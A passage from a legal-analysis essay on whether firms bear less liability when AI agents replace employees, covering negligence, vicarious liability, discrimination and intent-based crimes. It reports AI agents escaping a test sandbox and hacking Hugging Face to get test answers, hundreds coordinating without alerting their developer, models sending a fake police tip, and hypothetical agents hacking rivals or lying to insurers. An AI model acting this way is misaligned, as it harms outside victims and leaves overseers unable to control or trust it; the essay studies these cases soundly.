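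O'Keefe and colleagues also describe a case in which replacing one person leaves a victim with no remedy. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. The warden, angry at the prisoner, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The state is immune from suit, but federal law lets the prisoner sue the warden personally, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and sends the same false note. The federal statute applies only to a "person", so the prisoner can't sue the software. The medical staff were deceived, so they aren't liable either. The state is still immune, and there is no warden on whose behalf it would pay damages.

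The result depends on the state's immunity, which a private company doesn't have. But the example shows that an employee's liability can matter even if the employee never pays, because it gives the victim a legal way to collect from the employer, as vicarious liability does in private firms.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring "law-following AI" in high-stakes settings, meaning agents designed to refuse illegal actions even when users order them. They are most confident about this requirement for government work and unsure how much further it should extend. They report that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but they expect considerable demand for agents that don't, because every legal constraint makes an agent less useful to someone who wants to break the law.

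The law-following AI proposal would place legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically evaluates the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework* and finds an existing parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

### How much these deterrents do in practice

Employees seldom pay damages themselves. Sykes cites evidence from the 1940s and 1950s that employers very rarely use their right to recover money from staff. The explanation still makes sense: suing a clerk can easily cost more than the clerk has. Employers can also insure more easily, since one policy can cover everyone. Public employers often go further, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study that found near-universal indemnification of police officers, meaning that someone else pays the judgments against them. For most employees, the risk of losing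 their job is probably a stronger reason to be careful than the risk of having to pay a victim.

The employer doesn't pay for everything either. Suppose 60% of the harm from the clerks' errors comes from carelessness, and the rest from mistakes that a reasonable clerk could make. If the victims who suffered a third of the harm from carelessness sue and recover in full, the company pays for only a fifth of all the harm. Multiplying proportions like this is a practical way to estimate *s* for human workers, and it shows which facts affect *s*. Better evidence of carelessness, such as recorded calls, would help more victims of carelessness recover their losses, but it wouldn't help the victims of reasonable mistakes.

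Refusals are probably rare, although O'Keefe and colleagues offer no figures. They note that middle managers sometimes break the law to meet their superiors' targets, and hide it so that the superiors can't be blamed. In those cases the managers protect their superiors instead of restraining them.

Even rare refusals can matter when a plan needs many people. If a fraud requires ten employees, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40%. The real figure may well be lower, since managers can choose people they expect to comply, and employees take cues from one another. But managers cannot be sure they have chosen correctly, and that uncertainty also discourages fraud. Ten copies of the same AI model might give much less protection, because they would probably respond to the same instruction in the same way.

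Most of the personal deterrents have no obvious equivalent for software. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that current law treats AI as property that bears no duties or liability. They warn that liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add in *How to Count AIs* that it may be unclear which AI agent a court should punish, because agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge or vanish.

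The table lists the deterrents that apply when a person does the work, and what happens to each under current law when an AI agent does it instead.

| Deterrent | Who bears it | Does it survive replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Employer | Doubtful, because it requires a tort by an employee |
| Liability for careless selection, training or supervision | Employer | Probably, if courts apply the same duty to choosing and monitoring software |
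| Personal damages | Employee in law, but usually the employer or an insurer in practice | No |
| Dismissal and damage to a career | Employee | No; the firm can stop using the agent, but the agent has no livelihood to lose |
| Loss of a licence or disqualification | Employee | Only for people who still have to approve the work |
| Prosecution | Employee, and sometimes the employer | Not for the agent; people who direct it may still face charges |
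| Refusing or reporting an unlawful order | Employee, who may lose the job; the firm loses the worker's cooperation | Only if the developer has designed the agent to refuse or report |

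## What a firm answers for when an AI agent does the same work

Suppose an AI agent instead of a clerk tells the repair company's customer that the faulty boiler is safe to run until spring. The leak and the neighbour's injuries are the same as before, but no employee gave the advice, so the neighbour has to prove that the company itself was careless, persuade a court to treat the software like an employee, or sue the developer over a defective product. Customers and job applicants often have an easier claim, because contract and discrimination law place duties directly on the company.

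### Proving that the company was careless

Herbosch finds that deployers of AI agents in the United States face only negligence liability, and that no single duty of care covers all of them. The duty depends on the deployer's relationship to the victim. For example, a doctor who uses an AI tool owes care to patients. American law also imposes a general duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. That duty should cover a neighbour who suffers such harm, but it may not cover someone who only loses money.

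The neighbour then has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent. Choosing an agent clearly unsuitable for safety advice would probably be negligent, and so would failing to supervise a suitable one properly. Kolt suggests that companies that design, deploy or supervise AI agents could face a rule like the one for employers who carelessly select, train or supervise staff.

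Herbosch argues that the company could be negligent even if nobody could have predicted this particular mistake, because negligence law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable. A company that lets software give boiler advice can foresee that some of the advice will be dangerous. Kolt is less sure that a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

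American courts can use the Learned Hand test, named after the judge who set it out in 1947, to decide how much supervision is enough. Under this test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The agent in the earlier example causes $6 of expected harm per decision. If a human reviewer would cost $1.50 per decision and catch half of the harmful errors, the review would prevent $3 of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent.

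If the company pays for the review, it has probably taken reasonable care, and the neighbours bear the remaining $3. The agent then costs the company $7.50 a decision, compared with at least $8 for the clerk, so the company will switch to the agent. But the total cost to society is $10.50 with the agent and $10 with the clerk, so society will lose 50 cents a decision even though the company has supervised the agent properly.

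Good supervision can end a company's liability for an AI agent's mistakes, but it can't limit an employer's liability for a clerk's careless mistakes.

A court could close this gap by asking whether it was reasonable to replace the clerk. Keeping the clerk costs 50 cents more than running the reviewed agent and prevents $1 of harm, so the switch fails the Learned Hand test. Herbosch proposes something similar for product liability. Courts in design cases often compare a product with a safer alternative design, and Herbosch thinks the alternatives should include not using AI where people traditionally did the job. It is uncertain whether courts will ask deployers the same question, especially if they regard running the agent as a new activity rather than a new way of giving boiler advice.

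### Why proof is hard

The neighbour knows about one bad answer, but not the agent's error rate, what tests the company ran, or how often anyone reviewed the answers. Kolt calls AI agents black boxes both because researchers cannot yet explain systematically how the underlying models work and because outsiders know little about the agents' design and safety testing.

Even with the test results, a court may struggle to say whether an agent was good enough. Herbosch explains that no single measure captures accuracy, because some errors matter more than others. In the boiler example, a false alarm wastes an engineer's visit, while missing a dangerous boiler can kill someone. A company could truthfully report that its agent is right 99.7% of the time, and the court would learn very little from that figure about the risk to neighbours.

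The neighbour may have better evidence than before, because the company's log can show exactly what the agent told the customer, whereas a clerk and a customer might remember the call differently. But the log helps her less than a recording of a clerk carelessly giving the same advice, which would come close to winning the case because the company is liable for the clerk's carelessness. The log shows only that the agent made a mistake, so she still has to show what the company did wrong.

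She also has to prove that the company's carelessness caused her injury. If the company skipped the $1.50 review, she must show that the review would more likely than not have prevented the leak. But the review catches only half of the errors, so without evidence about this particular answer, the odds are exactly even and her claim fails. All the other victims have the same problem. The company can therefore save $1.50 a decision by skipping a precaution worth $3, without paying damages.

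Courts can avoid this problem with a rule called "loss of chance", which they so far use mainly in medical malpractice cases. If a doctor's carelessness deprived a patient of a 50% chance of recovery, the court can award half of the patient's loss. In a later essay, Herbosch suggests extending the rule to AI. The repair company would then pay half of each victim's loss, which would come to $3 a decision if every victim sued, and the review would be worth its cost.

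### Treating the agent as an employee

The law does not currently make a company liable for its AI agent in the way it is liable for a clerk. If it did, the neighbour would avoid most of these difficulties. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Software is not a person and cannot consent, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement's commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

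Lior would extend employer liability to AI by analogy. An AI agent cannot pay for the harm it causes, and its victims usually cannot protect themselves. The person who controls it can choose it carefully, monitor it, insure against its mistakes, and limit how much work it does. Liability without fault would give that person a reason to do all of these, while a negligence rule largely ignores how much work the agent is given.

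Lior's rule is stricter than the one for employees, because it doesn't require the agent to have done wrong or the harm to be connected with the job. Software cannot be legally at fault, so the person behind it would be directly liable, and nothing it did would count as outside the job. The repair company would pay for the agent's reasonable mistakes as well as its careless ones, but only for a clerk's careless ones. If the clerk and the agent were equally dangerous, the company would therefore face less liability by keeping the clerk.

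Lior notes that a firm can insure against vicarious liability, but not against direct liability for acts that the law attributes to it. A company that adopted Lior's view of its position might therefore have a gap in its insurance.

The argument that nothing an AI agent does can fall outside the job depends on Lior's 2020 view of AI systems as single-purpose and excessively loyal, with no truly independent conduct. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that a user has told to buy party supplies. While browsing, it starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. An employer would ordinarily not be liable if an employee did this, and Ramakrishnan thinks reaching a different result for the agent would strain the doctrine.

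Agents have already done things that their makers did not want. Anthropic, an AI developer, disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A legislature could still make firms pay for everything their agents do, but it would have to justify that choice on its merits, because the comparison with employees is an argument against it.

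Ramakrishnan's second objection is about how a court would decide that a machine was negligent. A court could assess an agent that visibly misjudges a risk, but sometimes a model produces an answer, such as a diagnosis, with no reasoning to assess. One solution is to compare the system's error rate with that of careful people doing the same work. But if nearly all doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, its error rate becomes the professional standard, so the model can never fall below it. Other tasks have no human comparison. Ramakrishnan's example is a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, burning it down.

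This objection is weaker when a firm has just replaced its staff. The repair company has years of records of how its clerks answered the same questions, and a court could ask whether a clerk who gave the agent's answer would have been careless. The comparison would become less useful as the records aged and the agent took on work that no clerk had done.

The outcome also depends on whether the court compares error rates or individual answers. If the agent makes fewer errors than the clerks did, a test based on error rates would clear the agent every time, even for advice that would plainly have been careless from a clerk. Judging each answer separately would be closer to the rule for employees.

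A third objection is that the agent's conduct can be the wrong thing to examine. Ramakrishnan describes a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model invented the answer, a court might call the model negligent. If it looked the answer up in a faulty database supplied by its developer, it may have behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability despite being at fault. The repair company could escape vicarious liability in the same way if its agent relied on an out-of-date safety manual.

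That is a good reason not to rely on vicarious liability alone. But employers already face both vicarious liability and liability for their own negligence, which can include giving clerks a bad manual. Ramakrishnan replies that combining the two for AI would distort developers' decisions. A developer worried about misuse could either train its model to refuse suspicious requests or check users' identities before giving them access. Liability for the model's negligence would encourage developers to train for refusals even where identity checks worked better.

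Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability could fill the "remedial black hole" in negligence law. Suppose a shop uses a robot to detain shoplifters, and it locks up an innocent customer because its developer never tested it properly. Courts have mostly refused to recognise a duty to take care not to imprison someone, so the customer would have no negligence claim against the developer. If the law treated the robot's act as false imprisonment and the developer as the robot's employer, the developer would have to pay. Ramakrishnan still prefers to expand negligence, partly because careless safety testers and data suppliers can also contribute to the harm, and it would be implausible to call them the robot's employers.

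Most of these objections concern developers, who may have no contact with a model once others are running it. Deployers give the agent its tasks and profit from the results, so the comparison with an employer fits them better.

### Liability that depends on control

An employer's liability has traditionally depended on its control over the worker. Kolt, drawing on another legal scholar, Oliver, therefore worries that firms will control their AI agents less to avoid liability.

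The boiler example shows how this could happen. Suppose courts made the company pay for all the agent's harmful errors, but only if it controlled how the agent worked. If the company set its own safety rules and reviewed the answers, it would pay $7.50 a decision to run the agent and $3 for the remaining harm, or $10.50 in total. Or it could buy a sealed service it couldn't adjust, skip the review and pay only $6 a decision. A company that looked only at money would choose the sealed service, and the harm would double from $3 to $6 a decision.

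The present test for employees partly guards against this problem, because an employer with the *right* to control the work can't escape liability merely by choosing not to supervise it. But a company can give up that right by contract, as businesses already do with contractors. Diamantis's proposal to treat some algorithms as employees has the same weakness, because it requires substantial control.

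Liability for careless supervision gives the company the opposite incentive, since failing to supervise its agent may itself be negligent. But the neighbour has to prove negligence, and she will have less evidence if the company collects little information about its agent. Kolt would put less weight on control and more on who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it.

### Promises and published statements

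Deployers find it much harder to avoid liability when an AI agent speaks to customers on their behalf. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

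Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements to someone who reasonably relies on them, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Herbosch treats the case as an example of the duty a deployer owes when it uses a chatbot to inform the people it deals with.

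The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But the result would probably have been the same if an employee had given the answer. American contract law also makes it hard for firms to avoid responsibility for what their software agrees to. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts that electronic agents make, even when no person has reviewed them. If the repair company's agent agrees to replace a boiler for $900, the company will probably have to honour the deal or pay damages.

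A German court has gone further, in a ruling that protects outsiders. In June 2026 a court in Munich treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as the company's own words and held it liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google could not rely on the protection that covers ordinary search results, and it said it would appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*).

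If the ruling stands, German law will treat a company that publishes an AI model's statements much like a newspaper that publishes its reporters' articles. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) calls the judgment ground-breaking and notes that courts have issued relatively few rulings on generative AI. The ruling's reach is limited, however, because Google both built the system and published the results, so the court did not have to choose between holding a developer or a deployer liable. American defamation law also generally requires the victim to prove some degree of fault, so an American court could reach a different result on the same facts.

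### Discrimination in hiring

Discrimination law also places duties directly on the firm. American employers can be liable for a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. An applicant making such a claim doesn't need to identify a biased recruiter, so replacing recruiters with software gives the employer no obvious legal advantage.

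In the leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing a supplier of hiring software. He says that more than 100 of his applications to companies using Workday's software were rejected, and alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that delegated screening to it. Under this theory the agent is Workday, not its software, so the question of whether a program can be an agent does not arise.

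In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss the California claims against Workday, which allege that its software screened out applicants in violation of state law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The claims had a sufficient basis because Workday has its headquarters in California, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

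The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, which Judge Lin provisionally allowed to proceed collectively in May 2025. In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions, that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age claim. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

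Whether applicants can sue as a group could matter more to employers than the basic rule. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court stopped about 1.5 million women from suing together, largely because thousands of local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions separately. If one program makes the decisions, applicants can argue that they all faced the same practice. An employer that replaces its recruiters with software may therefore face larger claims. Workday points to its customers' settings to argue that there was no common practice in its case either.

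### The developer's liability and financial loss

The neighbour can also bring a product liability claim against the developer. This might compensate her, but the repair company usually pays nothing directly, because it uses the agent and does not sell it.

Such a claim can be hard to win because, as Herbosch explains, courts usually treat an AI model's wrong answers as design defects, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence. The developer must also warn its customers about the agent's limits. If it told the repair company that a person should check all safety advice, and the company ignored the warning, the neighbour has a stronger case against the company. The developer might still be liable too, since American law sometimes holds people liable for enabling others to be careless.

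Ramakrishnan identifies two further limits of product liability. It covers products that someone has sold or distributed, so it probably wouldn't apply if the repair company built an agent and used it only in its own business. The rules were also developed to protect consumers, and they can give little protection to people who didn't buy or use the product. In one case, a man injured by a bomb made from fertiliser lost his claim against the manufacturer because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. If the people in the flat upstairs brought a claim, a developer might similarly argue that its agent did what a claims office would expect.

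Product liability also generally excludes pure economic loss, as does ordinary negligence. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case from 1931. A lender lost money after relying on an inaccurate audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared. It could not recover from the accountants because it had no contract or other special relationship with them. Courts worry that without this limit, one careless statement could create liability to an indefinite number of people.

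Ramakrishnan finds the result much less sensible for AI. If a stock trader's parrot escapes and makes clever-sounding remarks about the market, someone who invests on its advice and loses money has no claim against the trader. Under the same rule, someone who loses money to a deceitful AI model has no negligence claim against the developer who carelessly released it, although most people would see a large difference between the two cases.

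This rule applies equally to careless mistakes by employees and AI agents. The café that lost a week's takings after the boiler leak probably has no claim whether a clerk or an agent gave the advice. The firm's liability can differ when the worker deceives someone, because employers can be liable for an employee's fraud, but software may lack the intent that fraud requires. Employers can also be liable for supervising a dishonest employee badly. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, New York's highest court allowed such a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial. Ramakrishnan sees the decision as support for imposing a similar duty on AI developers, but courts have not yet done so.

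### New statutes in California and Europe

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars an argument like Air Canada's. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps the neighbour if the repair company tries to blame its software, but the statute does not create strict liability. She still has to prove her claim, and the company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault.

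The European Union has changed liability more for developers than for deployers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. The maker of a defective AI system is liable without proof of negligence for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, except for property or data used only for professional purposes. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is probably true.

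This would help the neighbour sue the developer, but it would not help the café, because the directive does not cover pure economic loss. The repair company would be liable under the directive only if it took on the role of a manufacturer, for example by selling the agent under its own name or substantially modifying it.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims sue deployers as well. If the victim proved harm and fault, courts could have presumed that the two were connected. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims against deployers therefore still depend mostly on national law, so the comparison with employees varies by country. In Germany, an employer can avoid liability for an employee's wrong by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. Replacing the employee with an agent may change little there except who has to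 prove what. French employers have no such defence, so they may gain more from the replacement. But French law also makes people liable for harm caused by things in their keeping, and a court might apply that rule to an AI agent.

### The case that existing law is enough

Herbosch thinks these difficulties call for adjustments, not a new system. The developer chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, so it is usually best placed to prevent harm and should usually bear the cost. Users should bear more of the cost when they understand the risks. If a doctor knows a tool's error rate and treats a patient solely on its advice, it makes little sense to blame only the developer. Holding users responsible also lets developers release imperfect but useful tools without paying for every misuse.

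On this view, deployers could have nearly the same liability as employers. Herbosch would judge well-informed and experienced deployers by a standard approaching strict liability. The repair company knows a great deal about boilers, and if it has tested the agent, it also knows how often the agent is wrong. So a company might avoid testing its agent to stay uninformed, though a court could treat the failure to test as careless. Ramakrishnan similarly worries that developers may avoid investigating risks that could later be used against them.

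Herbosch also argues that tort law has coped with uncertain causes and complicated technology before, most obviously in medicine. This is a good reply to the claim that courts cannot handle AI, but several of the tools Herbosch relies on, such as loss of chance outside medicine and stricter standards for informed users, are proposals rather than settled law. Herbosch accepts that the current rules may give deployers too little reason to act responsibly, because they never require precautions that cost more than the harm they would prevent. Without a presumption of causation or something like it, victims may have to bear the loss.

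Senior American officials have made a simpler version of the argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, and he and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules, according to Stanciuc. The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that current law is enough, because an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and nobody would be liable. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make developers liable in more cases.

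Even if Bessent is right about developers, a firm could still have a reason to replace its staff, because it pays for the developer's liability only through the price of the agent. If victims rarely win against developers, that price will include little of the cost of the harm.

### What the deployer pays, by type of harm

An assessor can estimate *s*, the share of the harm that the company pays for, as for the clerks, where it was a fifth. Suppose the company's own carelessness accounts for 30% of the harm from the agent's errors, compared with 60% for the clerks' carelessness. Suppose also that victims recover compensation for a fifth of that harm, rather than a third, because proof is harder. The company then pays for 6% of the total harm. It expects to pay $8.40 per decision with the clerk and $6.36 with the agent.

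Employer liability for AI agents would give the neighbours the same rights against the company as they had when a clerk made the mistake. It would raise the company's share of the harm to about a fifth and the agent's cost to $7.20. The company would still switch, because it would save $2 a decision in running costs and pay only 80 cents more for harm. It would keep the clerk only if it expected to pay for more than 40% of the harm the agent causes.

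The table compares what the deployer is likely to pay under current American law when an AI agent makes a mistake that would be careless if an employee made it.

| Type of harm | Compared with an employee, the deployer pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Less | The victim has to prove that the company was careless, and not just that the advice was |
| Property damage | Less | The same rule applies, and smaller losses may not justify the cost of proving it |
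| Economic loss to outsiders | About the same for careless mistakes; less for deceit | Most careless financial harm goes uncompensated either way, but an employer can be liable for an employee's fraud |
| Broken promise or false statement to a customer | About the same | The company is responsible for what it tells its customers, whether through staff or software |
| Discrimination in hiring | The same or more | The employer's duty does not change, and a single program may make group claims easier |

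## Wrongs that require intent: hacking, fraud and other crimes

A firm's liability for an AI agent's wrongdoing may differ most from its liability for an employee's where the law requires intent. Many crimes, and torts such as fraud, depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. The law does not treat software as having a state of mind, and the people who built or deployed it may not have intended what it did.

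Suppose a sales clerk at the repair company breaks into a rival's computers and copies its price list. The clerk has committed a crime and could go to prison. The company may be guilty too, even if it had forbidden the conduct, because American federal law attributes an employee's intent to the company if the employee was doing the job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. The rival can also sue for its losses.

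Now suppose the company tells an AI agent to find out why customers are leaving, and the agent breaks into the same computers without anyone asking it to. The rival loses just as much, and the company gets the same price list. A manager who ordered the break-in would be guilty, since using software to commit a crime is no excuse. But if nobody ordered it, there is no employee whose intent a court can attribute to the company.

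This could reward a company for not asking how its agent gets results. The company could set the agent a demanding target, supervise it loosely and profit from what it did. Managers who tried this with human employees would need to find one willing to risk prison.

### The Hugging Face attack

A real case of hacking that nobody ordered became public in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some of its internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know whose system it was, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

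Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The test was meant to run in an isolated environment, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated how the attack had developed. Basu (2026) summarises their findings in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on the test. About 1,200 of them began to coordinate, and about 700 joined the attack. Some wrote in messages that hacking real companies was outside the assignment, but most of the agents carried on, and none alerted OpenAI. The outside investigators examined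 only a small part of the episode and relied heavily on AI tools that sometimes missed evidence, so the account may be incomplete.

A secret plan involving 700 employees would have been much harder to sustain. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than one in 1,000. The agents' silence supports the earlier concern that many copies of similar software provide little of the protection that a large staff does.

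Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

None of these companies was replacing a hacker with an agent. OpenAI also built and ran the agents itself, so it knew far more about them than an ordinary deployer would. If it is hard to prove that OpenAI intended the attack, it would probably be harder to prove intent against a repair company that bought an agent to do office work.

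### The legal response so far

State officials acted first. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. Federal prosecutors have been more cautious. By late September, the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models in order to commit crimes, a description that does not fit OpenAI's test.

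Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. It is not asking for damages. It argues that it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

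LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law and AB 316, but the two together may not be enough. The anti-hacking law mostly applies to someone who *knowingly* accesses a computer without permission. AB 316 removes the excuse that the AI acted on its own, but LASST may still have to show that OpenAI had the necessary knowledge.

California sued on 16 November under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, which largely avoid this problem because the state should not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted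 that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI has responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The facts about its monitoring are unsettled. In July, OpenAI announced that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but the state alleges that OpenAI now claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

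If California wins civil penalties, OpenAI will have to pay something for the attack, which adds to the share of harm that a firm expects to pay for. But Hugging Face is not a party to the LASST suit, and California is seeking penalties and court orders, not compensation for Hugging Face's losses. The rule on pure economic loss could block a negligence claim by Hugging Face, since much of its cost was probably staff time, outside experts and rebuilt systems. Hugging Face may also not want to sue, as it has worked with OpenAI since the attack.

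### Why the federal hacking law may not apply

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its central offences apply to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation, or who goes beyond the access they have. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised at the time of the access.

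The Act also makes it a crime to cause damage recklessly, and another provision covers damage even if the defendant was not reckless. Both provisions apply only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, so a company that merely ran a careless test would seem to fall outside them. Victims can sue under the Act in some circumstances, but Congress expressly excluded claims for negligently designed software.

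Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the resulting gap to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on OpenAI's agents. The result, Ohm said, "would read like a criminal indictment" containing the defendant's own confession.

Ohm's substitution shows how differently the law treats the same acts, but it also changes what a person knew, and guilt depends on that knowledge. If an employee wrote that hacking Hugging Face was outside the assignment and did it anyway, the message would be strong evidence that the employee knew the access was unauthorised. The same message from an agent is not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew, unless someone there read it in time.

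Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil warns that nobody may be liable when an AI agent hacks a system or does something else that would be criminal if a person did it.

Ohm is more optimistic about civil law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's view that AI companies could be held accountable under state tort law or through the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive business practices. Ohm also sees a place for criminal law, but recognises that the need to prove intent may limit it. Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

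Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, thinks the intent problem will shrink as incidents accumulate. The first company whose agents hacked an outsider could plausibly say it did not know this could happen. Kajunju argues that no company can say so after the second, third or fourth case.

This argument is stronger for recklessness than for intent. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside computer once in every 100,000 tasks, and a company gives it a million tasks a year. The company should expect about ten break-ins a year and can be almost certain of at least one. But American tort law generally equates near certainty with intent only when the likely victim is a particular person or one of a small group. Courts do not treat a construction company as intending a worker's death, even if it builds so many bridges that a death is almost certain eventually. Someone who knows about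 a serious risk and unjustifiably ignores it is reckless, which describes a company that keeps running such an agent without better safeguards.

### False reports and fraud

The false tip that Anthropic's models sent to the police during testing involves a different kind of crime. American laws against false police reports generally apply to people who know the report is false. An employee who invented a tip could face prosecution. If an agent invents one and no person knows about it in time, it may be that nobody knowingly made a false report, even though the police waste the same effort and an innocent person may face the same suspicion. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delay, but the warning gave victims no new right to sue.

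For most businesses, fraud is probably a greater risk than hacking or false tips. Suppose clerks at the repair company sometimes tell landlords' insurers that an engineer has inspected a boiler when they know no one has. The insurers lose $40,000 a year by relying on these lies. The company is vicariously liable and expects to pay $30,000 of that loss.

If an agent makes the same false statements and causes the same loss, the insurers may be unable to prove fraud, because fraud requires someone who knew the statements were false or did not care whether they were true. The insurers could sue the company for negligence instead, but ordinary negligence often does not cover financial loss. If they recover nothing, the unpaid harm is $40,000 with the agent and $10,000 with the clerks, so liability gives the company a $30,000 incentive to use the agent.

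The difference could be even greater if courts would have awarded punitive damages against the company for the clerks' lies, because a victim who can prove only carelessness rarely gets them.

### Replacing intent with an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin propose that liability should not depend on what the software intended, and they suggest two main ways to achieve this. A court could presume that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could ignore intent and judge the conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care. In either case, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the agent would be responsible, because they are the ones who can reduce the risk.

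Ayres and Balkin argue that some intent requirements exist to protect human freedom and make little sense for software. In American defamation law, for example, a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs. An AI program has no such fear, so they would treat its false statements more like the output of a defective product. However, developers do respond to the threat of liability. If every false statement about a politician could lead to a lawsuit, a developer might train its model to avoid politics, and its users would lose useful information.

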